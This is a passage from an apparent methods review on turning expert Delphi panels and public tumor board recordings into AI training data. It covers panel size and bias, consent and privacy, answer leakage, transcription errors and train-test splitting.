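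This looks like the kind of caution that experts could teach a model, but it is only one item, and Gemini had been neutral about DORAs in the first phase. Gemini may have changed its rating because it had newer evidence, or because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Asking it the same question many times would help distinguish between these explanations.

Other panels have also reached different conclusions about these drugs. The seven experts in *Comprehensive management of chronic insomnia in Spain* considered one of them, daridorexant, appropriate for many kinds of patient. The Malaysian panel in *A Modified Delphi Consensus on Optimal Pharmacological Management of Insomnia* found DORAs effective but noted concerns about the long-term safety of insomnia drugs and the risk of dependency. Gemini's endorsement may have been too confident, but disagreement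 with one panel of six doesn't prove it was wrong.

The differences in reasoning are more relevant to the training proposal than the ratings. Gemini's instructions to rely on public sources without extrapolating partly explain why it never cited experience, practicality or timing. It has also never treated a patient, so it could hardly cite hands-on experience. The absence of practicality and timing is more informative, because published guidelines can discuss costs, staffing and the order of treatments.

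The comparison was also between six people and one model. All seven types had appeared by the fourth expert, which suggests that the first three together had missed at least one. A fairer comparison would count how often each expert used each type and see where Gemini falls among them, because whether a type appeared somewhere in a panel's answers doesn't show how much experts rely on it.

### The two training studies

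The running panel reached some form of consensus on 132 of 143 items (92.3%). The other 11 mainly concerned missed sessions, the length of long runs, fixed rest days and ways of monitoring fatigue. Some experts generally put more weight on keeping to a plan, and others on adjusting it to the runner.

Gemini gave neutral ratings less often than the experts, even though its written reasons often included conditions. It was also more definite about wearable devices and the maximum length of a long run. A test based only on its wording would have missed this overconfidence.

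The strength panel reached strong consensus on 60 items, conditional consensus on 94 and operational consensus on 5, which accounts for all 159 items. Yet Speed and Metwally also mention a limited number of items that did not reach consensus, including some about training to failure and recovery. The facilitator may have first classified these as divergent and later moved them to conditional consensus, which the rules allowed after an expert clarified an answer. If so, the records should keep both classifications so that a developer can see which agreements depended on the facilitator's intervention.

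There is a smaller discrepancy in the running study, where the methods section lists eight less experienced participants and the results mention three.

Conditional consensus was more than a way to rescue split votes. The senior experts in the strength study gave a 4 or 5 in 82% of their ratings. If at most four of the six had done so on each conditional and operational item, the overall share could not have exceeded 79%:

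(60 × 6 + 99 × 4) / (159 × 6) = 756 / 954 ≈ 79%

On some conditional items, at least five experts must have agreed with the statement. An ordinary Delphi study with a 75% threshold could have published these statements as general advice, without the conditions the experts attached.

The resulting guidance varies in quality. It suggests that training to failure may benefit advanced lifters in particular situations, such as the last set of an exercise that works a single muscle group. For lifts that involve several joints, it favors stopping one to three repetitions before failure. A model could learn from this who the advice applies to and when. The guidance on rest days for runners is mostly that decisions must be "deeply individualized". It lists factors such as training load and stress but gives no rule for weighing them, so a model trained on it would learn only to list what the answer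 depends on.

Gemini disagreed with the strength panel on four of the 159 items, including whether beginners should train to failure in lifts that use several joints. Speed and Metwally considered Gemini's answers well grounded in research but lacking in practical and safety judgment. They also concluded that Gemini helped the panels resolve disagreements and cover the relevant reasons sooner, but they had no comparison panel working without Gemini, so the study cannot show that it saved time.

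### One person's influence on the record

One facilitator wrote the items, checked Gemini's answers, asked the experts for clarification, labeled the reasons and classified the agreement. The facilitator also decided whether Gemini's reasoning matched the experts'. Speed and Metwally acknowledge that the facilitator was "not a neutral intermediary" and that the quality of the final principles depended directly on the facilitator's role.

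Even a helpful question from the facilitator can influence the reasons an expert gives. Suppose an expert writes "depends on the person" and the facilitator asks whether experience matters. The expert may say yes, and the record will contain a specific condition that the expert might never have raised. The answer could be correct, but it is weaker evidence of how the expert reasons than an unprompted one. Keeping the original answer, the question and the clarification would let developers decide how to treat such cases.

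Speed and Metwally defend using one facilitator as normal practice in Delphi research. They argue that few people in a specialized field know both the subject and the method well enough. They also fixed the categories in advance and documented the facilitator's decisions. They recommend that future studies test the method with several facilitators.

Fixing the categories prevented the facilitator from inventing new ones to suit the results, but choosing between them still took judgment. Another specialist might have classified many of the 94 conditional items as divergent. To check this, a second specialist could label a few hundred reasons and classify the matching items without seeing the first set of labels. Researchers could then calculate kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Without such a check, developers would do better to train on the experts' original ratings and reasons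 than on the facilitator's labels and summaries.

Other researchers can't yet do either, because the individual reasons are unpublished.

### What a single round leaves out

Speed and Metwally chose a single round, with no replies between experts, to get detailed reasons without pushing the panel toward agreement. They also wanted to avoid the fatigue and dropout of longer studies, some of which have lost more than 90% of their participants. The design has an advantage for training data, because no expert could change an answer just to go along with the majority.

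The disadvantage is that no expert had to answer an objection. In the weightlifting example, the three experts who approved of training to failure had advanced lifters in mind and didn't mention beginners, while the three who opposed it didn't mention advanced lifters. Combining their reasons assumes that each group would accept the other's point. Some of the opponents may think the technique is a bad idea for everyone and have mentioned beginners only as the most obvious case. The conditional recommendation would then misrepresent their views, and a model trained on it would learn a compromise that the panel never made.

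Later rounds can produce agreement on many statements that the first round leaves unsettled. In *Comprehensive management of chronic insomnia in Spain*, the experts rated 74 statements twice and held a structured discussion. They agreed on 36 statements in the first round. Of the other 38, one was removed, and they agreed on the remaining 37 in the second round.

An objection can also improve a statement that almost everyone accepts. In the survey on sedentary behavior, 98% of respondents agreed with the proposed definition of "standing still". Two people objected to the term because someone who is standing may still shift their weight from one leg to the other. Tremblay and colleagues changed the term to "standing", distinguished active from passive standing, and sent the revised text back to the participants. Unlike six separate answers, a record of that process would connect a specific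 objection to the change that followed.

Speed and Metwally accept that a second round may help when the items are unclear or the experts know less about the subject. It would also help with conditional consensus, even with a very experienced panel. The facilitator could send each expert the combined wording and ask whether they accept it and, if not, what they would change. For the strength study, that would have meant one more questionnaire with 94 items.

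## Choosing the experts and obtaining permission

Another questionnaire to the same six experts could correct misreadings of their views, but it couldn't add a view that none of them holds. Speed and Metwally deliberately kept their panels small, arguing that six carefully chosen senior experts supply all the reasoning that matters and that less experienced participants would dilute it.

### Whether six experts are enough

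The main evidence for small panels is saturation, the point at which another expert adds no new reasoning. In the running study, the first four experts together used all seven types of reason, the fifth added new conditions, and the sixth only repeated or elaborated on what others had written. In the strength study, all seven types had appeared by the fifth expert. Speed and Metwally report that the order of the experts made no difference.

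If that is right, the last expert added nothing new regardless of the order, so each important reason must have come from at least two of the six. If 20% of coaches hold a certain view, a random panel of six would include exactly one of them 39% of the time and two or more only 34% of the time. If the profession had many such views, some should have come from a single expert. Perhaps coaches hold few minority views, or the recruitment service found six people who think alike. The facilitator, who judged when a reason was new, may also have grouped different reasons together, for example by counting both "My runners improve with a fixed rest day" and "My runners improve without one" as reasons from experience.

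A panel can also reach saturation while missing views held elsewhere in the profession. If a share q of the profession holds a view, the chance that n independently drawn experts all lack it is (1 − q)ⁿ. With a panel of six, that chance is 26% for a view held by 20% of the profession (0.8⁶) and 53% for a view held by 10%.

| Share of the profession holding the view | 6 experts | 9 experts | 20 experts | 60 experts |
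|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 13% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 53% | 39% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 74% | 63% | 36% | 5% |

*Chance that nobody on the panel holds the view*

To have a 95% chance of including at least one expert who holds a particular view, an organizer needs 14 experts if 20% of the profession holds it and 29 if 10% does. Missing a minority view can matter, because the few doctors who often treat an unusual kind of patient may be the only ones who know when the usual advice fails. Some minority views are wrong, though, and a panel loses little by missing those.

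Even when an organizer invites experts at random, the ones who accept are not a random sample. For *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) invited random samples of English family doctors and mental health specialists to rate treatments, and only 7 to 9% took part. The rest may have had different opinions. An organizer can also get a wider range of opinions than random selection would give by looking for experts known to disagree with one another.

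Collecting ratings takes more experts than collecting reasons. In *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024) repeatedly drew smaller random samples from three large surveys, with 175, 333 and 553 participants, and counted how many items had the same median rating in the sample as in the full survey. Samples of 20 people reproduced 68% of the medians on average and samples of 60 reproduced 81%, although in one survey it took 80 people to pass 80%. Going from 80 to 160 people added only about 3 percentage points.

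This is a strict test, since a median of 8 instead of 7 counts as a failure. The participants also included patients, journal editors and regulators as well as clinicians, and a panel of similar specialists might reach stable results with fewer people. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a review of the method, suggests 8 to 23 participants and points out that each person in a panel of ten accounts for 10% of the result. In a panel of six, each accounts for 17%. The upper figure matches an older study that found stable results with 23 people, but Manyara and colleagues note that the study had only 23 participants to draw on, all with similar training.

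A developer who wants to teach a model how expert opinion is split needs about 60 experts. To collect experts' reasons, it makes sense to start with fewer people, choose them for their differences, and keep adding people until several in a row have offered no new reasons.

### What less experienced participants add

Speed and Metwally also gave the strength questionnaire to eight less experienced practitioners, who had relevant qualifications but had rarely designed programs on their own. Their ratings agreed in direction with the seniors' 65% of the time, but only 38% of their justifications followed the seniors' reasoning. More than half of their answers were vague, such as "progress over time". In answers about how to make training harder, all of the seniors but none of the juniors mentioned adjusting it to the athlete's condition according to how long they had trained.

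The 38% measures resemblance to the seniors rather than quality, because a junior who had a good reason to disagree with them would have counted as a failure. It also has no baseline, since nobody recruited a second group of seniors to see how often their justifications would match the first group's. Research on repeated panels suggests that they would match well below 100% of the time.

Some of the juniors' failings, including the vagueness, don't depend on that standard. A few juniors rated a statement highly and then wrote a reason that contradicted the rating, which would be poor training data whoever wrote it. A fairer test of the other failings would mix the two groups' justifications, remove the names, and ask outside coaches which ones they would act on.

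Experience outside the profession is also relevant. A patient who has lived with a treatment's side effects knows something about whether it is worth having, and a panel of senior specialists may not include such a person. *A minimum data set*, a project on spinal cord compression in the neck, addressed this by setting quotas before it recruited, with at least a fifth of the places reserved for people with lived experience of the condition and no more than half for surgeons.

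### Specialty, country and sex

Good evidence supports the limit on surgeons. Doctors tend to favor the treatments they provide. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) compared the ratings of the three vascular surgeons and six other physicians on a panel about surgery for a bulging abdominal aorta. Across 782 clinical situations, the surgeons rated the operation's appropriateness at 5.1 out of 9 on average, and the others rated it at 4.5. Their average ratings of its necessity were 6.8 and 5.8. The panel's summary ratings hid this division. The division also explained why the panel's conclusions differed so much from the surgical societies' guidelines.

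*Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments* (Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues, 2001) found the same pattern in a panel of 13 heart surgeons and cardiologists. The surgeons rated bypass surgery about 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than the cardiologists, and they rated angioplasty, in which a cardiologist widens the artery from inside, 0.6 to 1.2 points lower. A model trained on a panel of surgeons would probably recommend more surgery, and its users would find no warning of this in the text.

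Discussion narrows these differences but doesn't remove them. In the English experiment, 346 clinicians rated treatments for conditions such as chronic back pain, saw how their group had answered, and rated the treatments again. In the first round, family doctors rated cognitive behavioral therapy about 1.2 points lower on a nine-point scale than mental health specialists did. Carpenter and colleagues found that participants moved only about 0.3 points closer to their group's median in the second round for every point they had started away from it.

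The evidence on nationality is weaker. The 13 heart specialists came from five countries, and the only pattern Bernstein and colleagues found was that the Spanish members rated angioplasty higher for three of four conditions. Each country had only two or three members, so this may reflect those individuals rather than Spanish medicine. Carpenter and colleagues report that earlier studies also showed no consistent pattern by nationality. An expert's country still belongs in the record, because a recommendation can depend on which tests and drugs the expert's hospital has.

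Sex seems to matter less than specialty. In the English experiment, only women rated treatments more favorably when told to assume ideal resources. *Are sex and gender dimensions accounted for in NICE guidelines?* scored British guidelines on how well they considered differences between male and female patients, with lower scores being better. Guidelines averaged 3.92 when a woman chaired the committee and 4.14 when a man did. The gap is small, and women may have chaired committees on topics where such differences are harder to overlook.

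Some panels also include few women. *The representation of women on Australian clinical practice guideline panels, 2010–2020* found that women made up 41% of panel members overall but less than 10% of the panel for 36 of the 335 guidelines.

How much each expert talks in a transcript matters, as well as who is present. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, counted the words of outside experts who advised the US Food and Drug Administration at 49 meetings. The average voting member spoke about 1,250 words. Women spoke 187 fewer words than men, although they voted no differently. Statisticians spoke 373 more than physicians. Engineers, ethicists and other non-physicians spoke 213 fewer than physicians, but their odds of voting against a device were more than twice as high.

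Supervised fine-tuning weights every token equally, so a person who talks twice as much supplies twice as much of the training signal. A model trained on those meetings would learn relatively little from the engineers and ethicists who most often opposed approval. Developers can correct for this by giving each speaker equal total weight, if the transcript identifies the speakers.

### Financial interests

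Panels whose members have ties to industry seem somewhat more likely to recommend its products. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, by Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, combined the existing research and found that guidelines with financial conflicts favored the drug or device 1.26 times as often as guidelines without them (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.69). The results for guidelines alone are therefore consistent with no effect. Adding advisory reports, opinion pieces and reviews gave the same estimate with a narrower interval, 1.09 to 1.44. Most of the underlying studies could not rule out other explanations, such as conflicted and unconflicted authors writing about different drugs.

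A doctor who receives no payments from companies can still depend on a procedure for income. In one study of 12 guidelines, those with radiologists among the authors were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening. However, Nejstgaard and colleagues give an interval of 0.92 to 4.77 for this estimate, which is too wide for a firm conclusion.

Asking experts about their interests will not reveal every conflict. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a review in which 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts. Developers have interests too, and Google, which sells AI models, funded the hybrid Delphi study. The proposal may still be right, but an independent group should check the claim that six experts are enough, since a panel that small also makes the data cheaper.

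### What public tumor board recordings leave out

Li and colleagues selected videos for OpenTumorBoard, not individual experts. They searched YouTube for videos longer than twelve minutes with "tumor board" in the title, then removed lectures, other videos that weren't discussions of real patients, and recordings without usable slides. This left 219 meetings.

The search term excludes many countries. British hospitals usually call these meetings "multidisciplinary team meetings", and a French or Japanese hospital would normally use a term in its own language. Also, only organizations that want an audience post their meetings, and these are probably more often teaching hospitals, professional societies and companies that run courses for doctors than small rural clinics. They are likely to pick instructive or unusual cases. More than a third of the discussions concern cancer that has spread,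 and training data drawn from them would include few of the routine cases that a board approves in two minutes.

Some patients may be missing from the dataset for related reasons. A hospital that cannot offer a new drug or a genetic test has less to show in a video, so the dataset would rarely include its patients' constraints, such as a long journey to the nearest radiotherapy machine. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on YouTube may make the dataset less representative. They publish links to the videos, so other researchers could count the uploaders by country and type of hospital.

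People may also talk differently when they know that outsiders will watch. The best evidence comes from a very different setting, the committee that sets US interest rates. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares the committee's discussions before and after 1993, when members learned that the public would be able to read the transcripts. In theory, publicity makes people prepare better but also makes them less willing to stand out. The researchers found both effects, and their measure of influence suggests that better preparation outweighed conformity. In *Greater transparency at the Fed*, they describe the resulting debate as better informed but more sterile.

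Hansen and colleagues studied what members said, but the members' votes are less encouraging. According to Calomiris (2020), the Federal Reserve's governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only four of those dissents came after 1993. Regional bank presidents, who sit on the same committee, dissented 72 times in those later years. Calomiris believes that members now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting.

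If the doctors on a tumor board held back their disagreements because the recording would be public, the transcript would show polite agreement. Doctors have to think about how colleagues, patients and lawyers will react. A surgeon might hesitate to say on camera that a colleague's earlier operation was a mistake. A hospital could measure the effect by recording some meetings for internal use only and comparing how often the specialists contradict each other in those meetings and in the public ones.

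### Permission from the experts

Panelists in a Delphi study are often anonymous only to each other, since the facilitator generally knows who wrote what. Publishing their written reasons may break the promise of anonymity even if the organizers remove every name, because a coach who mentions preparing a national team for a particular race has identified himself. Models can also repeat distinctive passages from their training data, particularly when the dataset is small and the developer trains on it many times.

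Researchers don't always treat panelists as research participants. *Development of multidisciplinary, evidenced-based protocol recommendations and implementation strategies*, in which a panel wrote a protocol for a spinal operation, was exempt from ethics review because the work did not qualify as human-subjects research. For *Urinary Retention Evaluation and Catheterization Algorithm for Adult Inpatients*, a university ethics board approved the qualitative part of the study and the researchers obtained oral consent. Neither the exemption nor the consent settles whether a developer may train a model on what the panelists said. An exemption means no board had to review the study, and consent to a study about catheters doesn't obviously extend to a commercial product.

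Under US federal research rules, if a study collects identifiable information, its consent form must state whether researchers may remove the identifiers and reuse the information in later studies. An expert who agreed to that years ago probably expected the information to be used in another academic paper, not to train a model that might compete with them for clients. For old records, the safest course is to ask the experts again. For new records, organizers can ask separately about publishing the written reasons, training a model on them, and selling that model. If they pay the experts, the contract should state which of these uses the payment covers.

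Consent forms should also explain the limits of withdrawal. An organizer can delete an expert's answers from a dataset, but a model already trained on them will keep what it learned unless the developer retrains it without them. If the model only looks up the records when it answers a question, deleting them stops it from using them.

### Permission from patients and hospitals

The ethics statement for OpenTumorBoard says that "no independent patient-identifier screening was performed" beyond the protections already in the public videos. Li and colleagues therefore relied on whoever uploaded each video to have removed names, dates and faces. Three doctors checked 15 cases for accuracy and relevance, but not for privacy. Users must request access to the dataset, which limits the harm from any missed identifiers but does not detect them.

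Extracting every slide and transcribing every word of an hour-long video makes it much easier to find a name that viewers would easily miss, such as one that appears for two seconds in the corner of a scan. The released cases also include links and timestamps that lead to the exact moment in the recording.

Removing names may not be enough to protect a patient's identity. The US health privacy rules, HIPAA, let a hospital treat data as de-identified in two ways. It can remove 18 types of identifier, including voice prints, full-face photographs and dates more precise than the year, provided that it doesn't know of a way to identify the patient from what is left. It can also have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. A recording of a tumor board contains the doctors' voices and sometimes the patient's scans, and the discussion often depends on exact dates.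 A rare cancer, an unusual sequence of treatments and the name of the hospital may be enough for a neighbor to recognize the patient.

HIPAA binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not a researcher who downloads a public video. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data regardless of what kind of organization handles it. It requires special justification for using health information, and its exception for information that is already public applies only if the patient, rather than the hospital, made it public. The GDPR does not cover people who have died, although some countries' own laws do, while HIPAA protects patients' records for 50 years after death. This difference matters here because many patients in the dataset had advanced cancer and may have since died.

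Hospitals have a further reason to keep their own meetings private. US state laws protect many discussions in which doctors review one another's work, so that a patient's lawyer can't use them in a malpractice suit. Suppose a surgeon tells the board that an earlier operation left part of the tumor behind. The remark would help a model learn why the board recommended a second operation, but it would be just as useful to the patient's lawyer. Whether the law protects it depends on the state and the purpose of the meeting, and a hospital that gives the recording to an outside developer may lose the protection. The hospital should resolve these legal questions before it shares anything, including with a company whose model will transcribe or summarize the meeting.

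A recording may also have several owners, such as a hospital that owns the video, a speaker who owns the slides and a journal that owns a figure on one of them. Li and colleagues say they claim no right to redistribute the videos, slides or verbatim speech, so they release their own annotations with links to the originals. This respects the owners better than copying would, but if an uploader deletes a video, nobody can check that part of the dataset. Linking also doesn't settle whether a developer may train on the speech. The answer varies by country and remains in dispute.

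### What the documentation should state

Medical guidelines often don't describe their panels well. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a review of 431 guidelines from specialty societies, 67% of which did not report what types of professionals had taken part. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations* does much better with a single sentence, which reports 14 panelists, ten women and four men, from 12 countries, and lists how many were patients' representatives, researchers, ethics experts, regulators or drug company employees.

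A dataset for training needs that much and somewhat more:

- How the organizers found the experts, and how many they invited, recruited and lost along the way.
- Each expert's specialty, country, type of workplace and years of experience, linked to that person's answers by a code.
- Payments to the experts, their financial ties and the treatments they provide, along with the interests of the funder.
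- The same details about the facilitator.
- Groups that the organizers wanted to include but could not.
- The exact wording of the consent, the uses it allows and what happens if someone withdraws.
- For recordings, who uploaded them, what permission the patients gave, and whether anyone other than the uploader looked for identifiers.

These details can identify an expert who was promised anonymity. In a panel of six, "academic, Spain, 30 years' experience" may describe only one person. Organizers can publish totals for the whole panel and give the individual entries only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

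## Turning recorded meetings into training cases

Before a model can learn much from a recording in which doctors discuss several patients, developers have to divide it into cases, each with an input and a target text. To build OpenTumorBoard, for example, Li and colleagues turned 219 recordings, about 209 hours of video, into 611 cases with a total of 19,157 turns of discussion. The median case has 28 turns, seven slides and 17 minutes of talk. The team automated nearly all of the work, using OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 for most steps.

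### From video to case

After finding the videos, the software works through these steps:

1. A language model reads the transcripts and rejects unsuitable videos.
2. Whisper, a speech recognition model, writes down the words and when each was spoken.
3. Another program, pyannote, works out which stretches of speech belong to the same voice. It assumes that each recording has between one and ten speakers.
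4. GPT-5.4 gives each voice one of ten specialist roles, such as surgeon or radiologist, or labels it "other".
5. GPT-5.4 marks where the discussion of each patient starts and ends.
6. Image software takes a frame every five seconds, crops out the projected slide and discards near copies. GPT-5.4 keeps the readable slides with clinical content and writes a one-line caption for each.
7. The software uses timestamps to match what people said to the slide on the screen.
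8. GPT-5.4 summarizes the evidence available before the discussion, extracts the specialists' questions and answers, and writes up the board's conclusion. The software drops questions that mainly test general knowledge and rewords the rest in a consistent form, which leaves 16,215.
9. A language model removes anything in the input that gives away the board's decision.

Mistakes about who is speaking can do more harm than missing words. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) notes that a word given to the wrong speaker can attach a fact or a commitment to the wrong person. *Analysis of communication styles underpinning clinical decision-making in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings* (Soukup, Lamb and colleagues, 2023) describes a filmed meeting in which a British breast cancer board was about to discharge a patient with a benign abscess when a nurse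 asked, "Does anyone want to see the abscess?" After three more minutes of discussion, the board decided to review the patient instead. If transcription software had merged the nurse's voice with a surgeon's, the record would show a surgeon reconsidering the discharge. Nurses spoke for only 4% of the time on that board, so software would have little speech to recognize them by.

Voices are hardest to separate when people talk over each other, which happened in about 30% of the speech in one set of office meetings that Vispute and colleagues used. Whisper can also invent text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) cites a test on more than 13,000 clips in which about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had said. This happened more often with speakers who paused for longer. Tumor boards also have pauses, for example while someone looks for a scan.

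### When the input gives away the answer

Leakage is information in the input that reveals the answer the model is supposed to work out. Suppose a board has to decide whether to operate, and the case summary mentions what the surgeon found during the operation. A model can read the decision from the summary. If many training cases are like this, the model learns to look for the answer in the input, but it won't be there when a doctor asks about a new patient.

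Leakage is common in medical AI. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) cites a review of 92 studies that used a hospital database to predict events during a patient's stay. In 37 of them, the input included diagnosis codes that the hospital finalized only after the patient had left.

A case description based on later records can still help a model find the answer after the answer itself is deleted. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four language models different descriptions of the same emergency patients and asked them to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. The models were right 25.4% of the time when the description used the record made on arrival and the patient's earlier medical history. Their accuracy rose to 39.7% with a summary that a language model had written from the later hospital record, and to 45.3% with the history from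 the discharge report. Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version left these gaps almost unchanged.

The models may have picked up on other words, such as "melena" (black stools), a sign of bleeding in the gut. Some of the advantage is legitimate, because the arrival record lacked the account of symptoms that a doctor would normally take. But a person who already knows the diagnosis may also choose to mention the symptoms that fit it. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) adds that doctors' notes may describe a plan before anyone formally carries it out, so removing everything written after a certain time can also miss leaks.

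Li and colleagues therefore test whether the board could have known each statement when it made the decision. A language model reads the board's conclusion to identify the decision, then applies the test to the case summary, slide captions and questions. If the board met more than once about a patient, the test applies to the last decision, and the results of earlier treatments count as history.

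In the following invented case, a board decides to treat a tumor in a woman's liver with surgery, followed by the drug capecitabine.

| Line in the draft case | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "She had surgery for bowel cancer two years ago." | Stays | It happened before the meeting. |
| "Oxaliplatin then damaged the nerves in her feet." | Stays | The board knew how this earlier treatment had gone. |
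| "A new scan shows one 2 cm tumor in the liver." | Stays | The board met because of this scan. |
| "An MRI of the liver is pending." | Stays | The board knew that it was waiting for the result. |
| "Her CEA, a blood marker for bowel cancer, was 12." | Stays | The record doesn't show when she had the test. |
| "The surgeon removed the liver tumor in May." | Goes | It reveals the board's plan. |
| "The edges of the removed tissue were free of cancer." | Goes | Nobody could know this before the operation. |
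| "She tolerated capecitabine well." | Goes | It reveals both the plan and its result. |
| Question: "Should she have liver surgery?" | Stays | This is the decision the model should work out. |
| Question: "Were the edges free of cancer?" | Goes | No amount of reasoning from the earlier facts could answer it. |
| Question: "Since she tolerated capecitabine, should she have more of the drug?" | Goes | Trimming it would change its meaning. |

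Cutting the first half of the last question would leave "Should she have more of the drug?" The only drug still in the summary is oxaliplatin, so "the drug" would refer to the treatment that damaged her nerves.

When editing summaries and captions, the model may only delete text and must not add new content words. If a section ends up empty, the model must delete its heading too. Before Li and colleagues introduced this rule, the model tended to rewrite whole sections. In the invented case, it might have replaced the deleted lines with "She has not had liver surgery." That was probably true at the time of the meeting, but it isn't in the record. The model may paraphrase questions, but only with words from the cleaned case or the remaining part of the question.

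Some developers replace the answer with a placeholder instead. *MMRareBench* (2026), a set of test questions about rare diseases, does this with diagnosis names. Automated checks for remaining leaks and other faults then removed about 30% of the candidate questions. But placeholders can themselves be clues. When Zhu and colleagues used them to hide diagnostic terms in the summaries, a simple text classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%. Deleting the terms did not raise accuracy.

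For OpenTumorBoard, a language model then reread every edit and a random sample of text that the first reading had left unchanged. Li and colleagues repaired any edit that had changed a fact, added an unsupported one, or stated that something had not happened when the record didn't mention it. Most of the faults were inconsistencies within a case, such as a fact deleted from one question but left in another. Trimming had also made some questions refer to a different drug or date, as in the example above. In one recording, the board met after an operation to decide on another, but the summary centered on the wrong decision, so the researchers corrected it by hand.

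The procedure is careful, but some leaks probably remain. Language models made all the judgments, so the second reading may have missed the same things as the first. Li and colleagues describe the faults without saying how common they were. Statements with no clear date stay in, and the CEA result in the invented case could have come from a test after the operation. The procedure covers the captions but not the slide images, which many of the tested models also see. A slide showing tissue from the operation would reveal the decision even if its caption did not.

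Recorded meetings have an advantage over hospital files because the presenter usually describes the patient before the board discusses what to do. A developer could build the input from only what was said and shown before the discussion began. This wouldn't help if the presenter already knew the outcome, which is likely in some teaching videos.

Developers should also keep the lines deleted from the input in a separate file, because they may be the only evidence of whether the board's decision turned out well.

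### What the quality checks measured

Three reviewers checked the software's work on 15 randomly chosen recordings, which contained 53 cases. The software found the right number of cases in every recording and placed 104 of the 106 starts and ends correctly. It also gave 131 of 136 speakers the right role and found 291 of the 311 slides that presenters showed. Li and colleagues do not report how often the transcripts contained a wrong word or attributed a sentence to the wrong speaker. The figure for roles counts each speaker once, so getting the role wrong for a surgeon who talks for half the meeting counts the same as getting it wrong for someone who speaks twice.

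Three physicians separately rated the content of 15 cases, including 447 question-answer pairs. Two rated each case, and another physician decided where they disagreed.

| What the physicians rated | Items | Final rating "high" | First two ratings identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the question relevant to this patient? | 447 | 76.5% | 60.0% |
| Is the answer clinically accurate? | 447 | 92.6% | 79.2% |
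| Does the discussion support the answer? | 447 | 94.4% | 79.4% |
| Does the summary cover the key facts? | 15 | 100% | 80.0% |
| Is the summary faithful to the presentation? | 15 | 100% | 93.3% |
| Is the conclusion faithful to the board's decision? | 15 | 100% | 73.3% |

The perfect scores are less certain than they look. The first two physicians disagreed about 4 of the 15 conclusions, so each of those four must have received a rating below "high" from at least one of them. The sample is also small. Even if 18% of the dataset's conclusions were unfaithful, a random sample of 15 would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

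Agreement on relevance was especially low. Two people rating at random, in the same proportions as the final ratings, would have agreed about 62% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians did. The comparison is rough because the physicians' first ratings may have followed different proportions. Still, a developer wanting to keep only the relevant questions would need a clearer definition of relevance.

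None of the ratings measured whether a summary revealed the decision, so a summary that reported the result of the operation could have scored "high" for both coverage and faithfulness.

The ratings also can't show that the board was right. A conclusion is faithful if it records what the board decided, even if the decision harmed the patient. The physicians did judge whether individual answers were clinically accurate, but their judgment is another expert opinion and doesn't show how the patient fared.

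### Keeping each meeting on one side of the split

Li and colleagues used 60% of the data for training, 30% for testing and 10% for validation, which meant choosing between versions of the model. They divided the data by recording, so all the cases from one meeting went into the same set. The test set has 66 recordings, 184 cases and 4,844 questions.

Dividing the questions at random would have been much worse. The dataset has about 27 questions per case, so most patients would have appeared in both training and testing, and a model could have answered some test questions by remembering the patient. Dividing by case would prevent this, but the same specialists and their treatment preferences would still appear on both sides. Text about one patient could also end up in the next patient's case, because a doctor may compare the two or the software may misplace the boundary between discussions.

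How cases are divided between training and testing can greatly change how well a model appears to perform. *Limits of Predicting Colorectal Cancer PDX Engraftment* tried to predict which pieces of human tumor would grow in mice, using 1,007 attempts, some of which came from the same tumor. When the researchers divided the attempts at random, the model ranked a success above a failure about 68% of the time. When they kept all the attempts from each patient together, this fell to 55%, barely better than guessing.

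A developer won't always be able to spot the problem from unusually high scores. In *The Neighbour's Label*, Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to predict what kind of remark, such as a question or an offer, would come next in a conversation. The models saw four similar examples with the right answers. When the examples could come from earlier in the same conversation, the models did better if the next remark was of the same kind as the last and worse if it was different. These effects partly canceled out, and overall accuracy changed by between −5 and +4 percentage points.

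Amini and colleagues recommend dividing the data by conversation before cutting it into smaller pieces. They also recommend removing the test conversation from any collection of examples the model can search. The same precaution applies to developers who give the model expert records when it answers, rather than training it on them. Of the 78 dialogue studies that Amini and colleagues reviewed, 22 did not clearly state how they had divided the data.

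Splitting the data by recording can still put videos from one hospital in both the training and test sets. To find out whether a model works at a hospital that was not in its training data, developers would have to put all of each hospital's videos in the same set. They could also test on meetings posted after the model's original training ended, in case that training included transcripts of older videos.

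### What disappears when speech becomes prose

Spoken discussions are full of hesitation. Soukup and colleagues transcribed 24 case discussions in detail, totalling about 72 minutes, and counted 248 sounds such as "um" and "er", 168 unfinished sentences and 599 pauses longer than a tenth of a second.

Transcription removes many fillers and false starts before a language model rewrites anything. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a style of transcription that records what speakers meant to say and omits both. *UMAI* (2026) notes that Whisper reportedly drops many fillers, and that another recognizer, Qwen3-ASR, correctly transcribed only 704 of 3,072 fillers.

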